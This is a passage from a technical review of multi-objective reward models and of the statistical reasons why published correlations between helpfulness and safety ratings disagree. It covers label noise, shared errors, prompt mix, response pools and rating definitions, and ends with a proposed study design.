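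Wen and colleagues trained the heads and the combined score together and compared this with a two-stage method, similar to ArmoRM's, of training the heads first, freezing them and then learning to combine their outputs. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least two points, the combined score picked the right response 96.3% of the time with joint training and 85.5% with the two-stage method. The test labels came from the same GPT-4o procedure as the training labels, so these figures measure how well each model reproduced GPT-4o's judgements.

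### Training preferences and attributes together

ArmoRM's frozen backbone limits what its heads can learn, because a distinction that is missing from the features cannot appear in any weighted sum of them. Zhang and colleagues trained the backbone as well. Their model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and a set of heads for attributes, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(r_s(x, y_c) - r_s(x, y_r)\big)}_{\text{preference pairs}} + \underbrace{\lVert r_{\text{attributes}}(x, y) - \text{ratings} \rVert^2}_{\text{rated responses}}$$

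Here *r*<sub>s</sub> is the preference head's score, and *y*<sub>c</sub> and *y*<sub>r</sub> are the chosen and rejected responses. The two losses can use different examples. In the main experiment, the preference pairs came from Skywork80K and the ratings from HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to train a small language model on prompts from a different source, and separately to choose the best of up to 405 responses. Adding the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models worked well in reinforcement learning, but the combined score did worse than the preference model alone at choosing among responses. The researchers blame the weaker attribute model. SMORM beat the other methods in both tests. It did about as well with the preference head alone as with the average of all its heads, so the attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving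 the shared features.

To explain this result, the researchers prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score *r*<sub>m</sub>:

$$r_m(x, y) \ge c\, r_s(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

where *c* and ε are constants. The proof assumes that preference and the attribute scores are, on the whole, positively correlated. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because chosen responses usually have higher total ratings. HelpSteer2's helpfulness rating is close to an overall judgement, so the assumption is plausible there.

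The guarantee is much weaker for attributes that conflict because it covers only the average, which still rises if helpfulness rises by 0.4 while safety falls by 0.3. A higher preference score also raises only the guaranteed minimum for that average, so the response with the higher preference score could have the lower average. HelpSteer2 has no safety rating, so the experiment could not test whether joint training brings helpfulness and safety scores closer together or pushes them apart.

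### Weighting safety heads by entropy

A reward model can also split safety into many heads, each of which needs its own weight. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. The language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rated responses from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on each rule from 0 to 1.

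For each rule, the researchers calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is zero when every response has the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. They also measured the rule's accuracy, meaning how often it favoured the response that people had preferred. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each correlation is based on only ten rules, although a later check with 20 rules and a smaller rating model gave −0.89.

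Their method, ENCORE, gives each rule *k* with entropy *H*<sub>k</sub> the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with τ set to 2. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, these are the same for every prompt and need no training. The table gives accuracy on two of RewardBench's safety tests and on all five combined. All four models started from the same Skywork reward model.

| Reward model | Do Not Answer | XSTest, safe questions | All five tests |
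|---|---|---|---|
| One preference head | 80.8% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Ten heads, gating network | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Ten heads, entropy weights | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

ENCORE's lead over the other ten-head models comes almost entirely from Do Not Answer, where refusing is correct. On the safe questions, it did slightly worse than the gating network and preferred the refusal more than a quarter of the time. A single preference head trained without the Skywork starting point did far worse, preferring the refusal on 86.4% of them. Splitting safety into specific rules seems to help a reward model recognise harmless questions, but the choice of weights contributes little to this.

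The reasoning behind entropy weighting is also weak. Li, Chen and colleagues compare a high-entropy rule to random guessing, but entropy measures only how spread out the ratings are. If half of the responses in a dataset are unsafe, a rule that identifies them perfectly has an entropy of 0.69, while a rule that labels a random 5% of responses unsafe has an entropy of 0.20. ENCORE would give the random rule 28% more weight. The paper's theorem does not rule this out, because it defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one that fails to rate correct responses higher. Entropy and accuracy are linked in these ratings, but the link may not hold for a dataset with a different mix of safe and unsafe responses.

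Entropy weighting also doesn't account for correlations between the rules. If five rules all give high scores to refusals, refusal counts five times. The model has no helpfulness head, so nothing in the reward would offset this overcounting.

### Looking inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduced software for studying how reward models work internally and applied it to ArmoRM and to Skywork-Reward, which has a single head. Nadaf represented each of four groups of RewardBench pairs (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) by a direction in the model's feature space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

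| | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between the four directions | 0.341 to 0.954 | 0.534 to 0.917 |
| Overlap between the ten components that contribute most | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

No cosine was negative in either model, so helpfulness and safety did not point in opposite directions. This is poor evidence that safe responses are also helpful. Skywork-Reward has only one head, so its four directions must come from differences between preferred and rejected responses, and the ArmoRM figures appear to use the same method. A reward model learns to separate preferred from rejected responses of every kind, so the directions would share a general "preferred" component even if people preferred refusals in one group and full answers in another.

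The overlap figures compare the ten internal layers that contributed most to the score in each group. An overlap of 0.43 means that two groups share six of the ten, and 0.82 means they share nine. Nadaf attributes the lower overlap in ArmoRM to its multi-objective design. But ArmoRM's backbone learned from a single preference score, and its developers froze it before adding the 19 heads, so any difference inside the backbone must come from the original model. The heads could affect the result only through the direction used to read out the score. By default, that direction is the plain average of all 19 heads, without gating or verbosity correction. Running the same analysis on the original single-score model would show whether the lower overlap comes from that model or from the added heads.

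Nadaf also found that a component's contribution to the score did not predict how much the score changed when its activity was replaced. For ArmoRM, the average correlation between the two was −0.03. The overlapping components are therefore not necessarily the ones the model depends on.

The software includes tests for superficial preferences. Lengthening a response barely changed ArmoRM's score, while confident wording and extra formatting raised it. This pattern would be expected if the developers had removed the effect of length but not of other aspects of style. However, the length test used three pairs of responses and the others two each, and Nadaf describes effect sizes from such small samples as unstable.

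A more informative test would use the 19 heads individually, which the software allows. An analyst could use each head's weight vector and the features of a set of responses to calculate the correlation between the scores from the safety and helpfulness heads, separately for harmful and ordinary prompts, before and after the verbosity correction.

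## Why measurements of the same two attributes differ

Published measurements of the relationship between helpfulness and harmlessness differ widely. The tau between them is −0.08 in the human labels that Li and colleagues analysed, while the Spearman correlation is about −0.65 in the reward model scores of Lee and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from using different measures, since the agreement rate behind the second figure converts to a tau of −0.48. The two taus still differ by 0.40, although both sets of responses were to mostly harmful questions.

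The labels may be noisier than the scores. The studies could also differ in their prompts, responses, or criteria for helpfulness and safety.

### Noise in the labels

Random errors in two sets of ratings pull the correlation between them towards zero. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the usual formula for this attenuation, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

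$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\, \rho_y}$$

Here ρ<sub>x</sub> and ρ<sub>y</sub> are the reliabilities of the two ratings. A rating's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same attribute. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of −0.6 is measured as −0.3. Collecting more responses makes the −0.3 easier to distinguish from zero but does not move it closer to −0.6.

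For comparisons, a label can count as +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. The product of two annotators' labels is then +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their agreement rate is *a*, the average product is 2*a* − 1, which serves as the reliability. The following correction uses the agreement rates that Ji and colleagues report for BeaverTails.

1. The reliability of the helpfulness labels is 2 × 0.6239 − 1 = 0.248.
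2. The reliability of the harmlessness labels is 2 × 0.6091 − 1 = 0.218.
3. The attenuation factor is √(0.248 × 0.218) = 0.233, so less than a quarter of the true association would be visible.
4. The observed tau is 1 − 2 × 0.5383 = −0.077.
5. The corrected tau is −0.077 / 0.233 = −0.33.

Under these assumptions, the two labels would conflict on about two thirds of pairs if they had no errors. Noise therefore accounts for about 60% of the gap between the labels and the reward models.

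The correction is probably too large. The agreement rates come from the biggest BeaverTails release, while the conflict ratio comes from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. Dai and colleagues found agreement rates of 69.00% and 66.53% in their first round of labelling, which give a factor of 0.354 and a corrected tau of only −0.22.

A reward model's accuracy gives a rough check on which rates are more realistic. If errors are independent, an agreement rate of 62.39% means that each annotator gives the correct helpfulness label about 75% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could match only that share of the labels. But the reward model that Ji and colleagues trained on the smaller BeaverTails release matched 78.13% of the held-out test labels. Either those labels were more accurate than the agreement rate implies, or the errors were partly predictable. The rates from Dai and colleagues imply a limit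 of 81%, which is consistent with this result.

### Errors that two labels share

The attenuation formula also assumes that errors in the two labels are unrelated. This is doubtful for BeaverTails, where the same crowdworker ranked the responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who considers a comparison carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise picks a response at random. If careful annotators always agreed, the BeaverTails agreement rates would mean that annotators were careful roughly half the time. If lapses on the two rankings were independent, an annotator would choose both labels for a pair carefully 23% of the time, which is the factor in step 3. But someone who is tired or rushed will probably be careless about both rankings. If lapses always coincided, an annotator would choose both labels carefully 48% of the time,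 and the corrected tau would be −0.077 / 0.48 = −0.16.

Careless labels on the two attributes can also be correlated. If annotators marked the same response as better on both attributes in a fifth of the careless pairs, the corrected tau would be −0.37. If they marked opposite responses in those pairs, perhaps because they expected a conflict, it would be +0.06. Agreement between annotators on each attribute would be the same in both cases, so agreement rates cannot be used to determine which correction is right.

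*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the same problem for continuous measurements. If *x*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>0</sub> are the true values and the two measurements share an error with variance σ<sub>c</sub>², then

$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = \text{Cov}(x_0, y_0) \pm \sigma_c^2$$

Shared error adds a positive correlation when it moves both measurements in the same direction, as a halo effect would, and a negative one when it moves them in opposite directions. It can therefore strengthen, hide or reverse the correlation between two attributes, whereas independent errors can only weaken it.

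### Evidence that noise is not the whole explanation

Training a reward model on thousands of labels should average out much of the annotators' random error, and annotators agree fairly well on whether a response is safe. So if noise were hiding a strong conflict between helpfulness and safety in BeaverTails, a helpfulness reward model should give unsafe responses clearly higher scores than safe ones. Ji and colleagues plotted these scores for their test set and found that helpfulness was "not significantly correlated with the safe meta-label". They give no coefficient, and the plots pool responses to different prompts, so a modest conflict could have gone unnoticed, but a correlation as strong as −0.65 would have been hard to miss.

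Reward models make errors too, and independent errors would have weakened the correlation that Lee and colleagues found. If their scorers had a reliability of only 0.60, the correlation between Yang and colleagues' two preference models, correcting for those errors would change the Pearson correlation from −0.67 to −1.12, which is impossible. The scorers must either be more reliable than that or tend to err in opposite directions on the same responses, for instance on refusals.

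Noise also fails to explain the weak link between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.06, with agreement (kappa) of 0.548 for verbosity and 0.791 for helpfulness. Treating kappa as reliability gives

$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{0.548 \times 0.791}} = \frac{0.06}{0.658} = 0.09$$

This overcorrects slightly, because the published ratings combine several annotators' scores, which makes them more reliable than one person's. Allowing for three annotators gives a correlation of 0.07. Using the much lower agreement from the first stage of annotation would raise it only to 0.15. The HelpSteer2 ratings would have to be about as noisy as the BeaverTails comparisons for the correlation to reach the 0.26 found in the original HelpSteer.

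### The mix of prompts

Helpfulness and safety ratings can be positively correlated on one kind of prompt and negatively correlated on another. The following invented ratings are for responses to two users, one who asks how to store cooked rice and one who asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi network.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Full instructions with time limits | 9 | 9 |
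| Rice | Correct but brief | 7 | 8 |
| Rice | Vague | 5 | 8 |
| Rice | Says to leave it out overnight | 3 | 3 |
| Wifi | Complete method | 8 | 3 |
| Wifi | Part of a method | 6 | 4 |
| Wifi | A few hints | 4 | 4 |
| Wifi | Refusal | 2 | 9 |

The correlation is +0.86 for the rice responses, because bad advice about food is both unhelpful and dangerous, and −0.86 for the wifi responses. The within-prompt correlation across both prompts is zero, and pooling all eight responses gives +0.09. An analyst who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the two attributes were independent, although they are closely related on each prompt.

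The overall result depends on the share of each kind of prompt. If *p* is the share of response pairs that come from harmful prompts, then

$$\tau = (1 - p)\,\tau_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,\tau_{\text{harmful}}$$

If tau is +0.3 on ordinary prompts and −0.5 on harmful ones, a dataset with 10% of its pairs from harmful prompts would have an overall tau of +0.22, and one with 90% would have −0.42. At 37.5%, the overall tau would be zero. None of these figures would show how a model behaves with a different mix of users.

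Developers change the mix of prompts as they work. In each of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues adjusted the proportions of prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled well, and safety prompts that it did not handle well. From the second round, they added new red-teaming prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model. A correlation calculated from all three rounds would partly reflect those decisions.

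Differences in prompts probably explain little of the gap between the labels and the reward models, since both figures come mostly from harmful questions. Lee and colleagues' scorers also gave nearly the same correlation on BeaverTails (−0.657) as on HH-RLHF (−0.652), which includes many harmless requests. This would be surprising if the scorers' safety scores depended on the question, but not if they were mostly unaffected by whether the question was safe, as with Tanwar and Atanasova's models.

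The mix of prompts matters more when comparing these figures with evidence from everyday conversations. Wang and colleagues suspect a positive link between helpfulness and safety in a dataset of mostly ordinary requests, so their suggestion does not contradict a negative correlation on red-team questions.

### The responses available for comparison

A correlation also depends on which responses the researchers collected. Suppose that a user asks how to take revenge on a former employer, and the model can respond in three ways:

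- It complies with a harmful plan, which scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for safety.
- It refuses without explanation, which scores 2 and 8.
- It explains how to file a complaint or seek legal advice, which scores 7 and 9.

Changing only the proportions of these responses changes the correlation from −1 to +1.

| Compliance | Bare refusal | Safe and informative | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | −1.00 |
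| 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.52 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.37 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.12 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | +1.00 |

The first and last rows show perfect correlations because each pool contains only two kinds of response, and every response of a kind has the same scores. Real responses vary more, so their correlations would be weaker.

If a model can only comply with a harmful request or refuse it, its helpfulness and safety ratings tend to be negatively correlated. The correlation weakens when the model learns to offer lawful alternatives, even though complying is as dangerous as before and still the most helpful response. A correlation measured on responses from an older or weaker model may therefore overstate the conflict between helpfulness and safety in a newer one.

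Even a model trained for both attributes does not always offer such an alternative. Ji and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B this way. When asked how to "get rid of homeless people", it recommended housing, mental health care and job training, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store, it said only that theft is illegal and can have serious consequences.

Dai and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the response pool. They gave the same evaluation prompts to Alpaca-7B and the model from each of their three training rounds, then scored the responses with the same reward and cost models. The responses became safer and more helpful with training, but the researchers published scatter plots instead of correlations. Each model also gave only one response per prompt, so a within-prompt correlation would require more samples.

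The −0.08 and −0.48 correlations also come from different pools of responses. Lee and colleagues scored short answers from a Llama 2 model. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues sampled Alpaca-7B at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common and responses more varied. Neither paper reports what share of responses complied, refused or offered a safe alternative, so it is unclear which pool should show more conflict between the two attributes.

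### What counts as helpful or safe

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a fuller, better organised answer. Their annotators should mark the fuller answer as more helpful and the refusal as safer. If annotators were instead told to treat harmful advice as unhelpful, they would prefer the refusal on both attributes, so the two ratings would agree for the same pair of responses.

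A formula shows how quickly this can change a correlation. Let *H* be helpfulness judged regardless of harm and *S* be safety, both with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of *r*. If raters include safety in their helpfulness rating with weight *k*, so that they report *H* + *kS*, the correlation between the reported helpfulness and safety is

$$r' = \frac{r + k}{\sqrt{1 + 2kr + k^2}}$$

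| Weight on safety within helpfulness | Correlation with safety if *r* = −0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.50 |

HelpSteer2 treats helpfulness as an overall judgement, so its raters may have given safety some weight when scoring helpfulness. BeaverTails told annotators to exclude it. If raters gave safety half as much weight as everything else in their helpfulness scores, the negative correlation between helpfulness and safety would disappear.

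The definition of safety varies too. BeaverTails crowdworkers at first disagreed most about whether an incorrect response was also harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The final guidelines count a factual error as unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, law or morality. For example, a wrong account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe, but the claim that eating 4,000 mg of salt is harmless counts as unsafe. The helpfulness ranking ignores correctness, so the error about salt lowers a response's safety rating but not its helpfulness ranking. In the clinical ratings discussed earlier, a similar error would probably lower both.

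As written, these definitions don't explain the gap. Judging helpfulness regardless of harm should make the conflict stronger, yet the labels collected this way show the weaker one. But a reward model may learn something other than what its annotators' instructions describe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that each objective is "defined operationally by the reward model that scores it". Their two scorers learned from different halves of HH-RLHF, and refusing is seldom the right response in the helpfulness half.

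Scorers trained on the Peking University labels gave results much closer to those from human labels than to the −0.48. The BeaverTails helpfulness scores had no clear relation to the safety labels, and tau was between 0 and −0.20 in the pairs that Vu and colleagues selected. The scorers' training data is therefore the best-supported explanation for the part of the gap not due to noise, although the studies also used different language models, and Lee and colleagues appear to have compared responses across prompts.

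### A study that could separate the causes

Testing these explanations would require one set of responses that both people and reward models score. Half of the prompts could be ordinary and half harmful, with several responses to each. The responses to harmful prompts should include compliance, bare refusals and safe alternatives. Researchers would record the length of every response and calculate all correlations across responses to the same prompt.

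| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One rater per response, then the average of several | The correlation moves away from zero as raters are added |
| Shared errors | Both ratings from one person, then from two people | The correlation changes |
| Prompt mix | Ordinary and harmful prompts | The correlations differ, perhaps in sign |
| Response pool | With and without the safe alternatives | The conflict is weaker with them |
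| Definitions | Helpfulness with harm excluded, then included | The correlation rises when harm counts |
| Scorers' training data | Reward models from HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF | The correlations differ on the same responses |
| Length | Before and after holding length fixed | The correlation shrinks |

With labels as noisy as those in BeaverTails, averaging five independent ratings of each attribute per response would raise the attenuation factor from 0.23 to 0.60. Different people should rate helpfulness and safety, so that one person's lapse or overall impression cannot affect both.

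Some raters should also rate the same responses again later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators give consistent answers at different times, with different wording and with the responses in a different order. It then uses people's contradictions of their own answers to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from artifacts, and disagreements between consistent people to estimate how much comes from real preferences. The attenuation formula treats both kinds of variation as noise when its reliabilities are based on agreement between annotators. If two people consistently disagree about whether a blunt warning is helpful, averaging their ratings hides a real difference between them.

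Comparing only two responses at a time would make such differences harder to study. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a common statistical model of choice, correlations between people's preferences for different responses cannot be estimated from pairwise choices. In the simplest case, where every response is equally popular on average, each pair splits 50–50 whether or not people who like one response tend to like another. Researchers can identify these correlations by asking people to choose the best of three responses. The theorem is about correlations between responses, so researchers can still use pairs to count how often helpfulness and safety labels conflict.

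BeaverTails may already contain enough data for two of the tests. Crowdworkers reported how certain they were of each ranking on a scale from 0 to 3. If noise makes a strong conflict look weak, the conflict ratio should be higher among the rankings they were most certain about. The larger release has an average of 3.34 annotations for each question and answer, all from different people. Where two people ranked the same pair of answers, an analyst could compare one person's helpfulness ranking with the other's harmlessness ranking. If the tau differed clearly from the tau for rankings by the same person, shared errors would be affecting the published figure.
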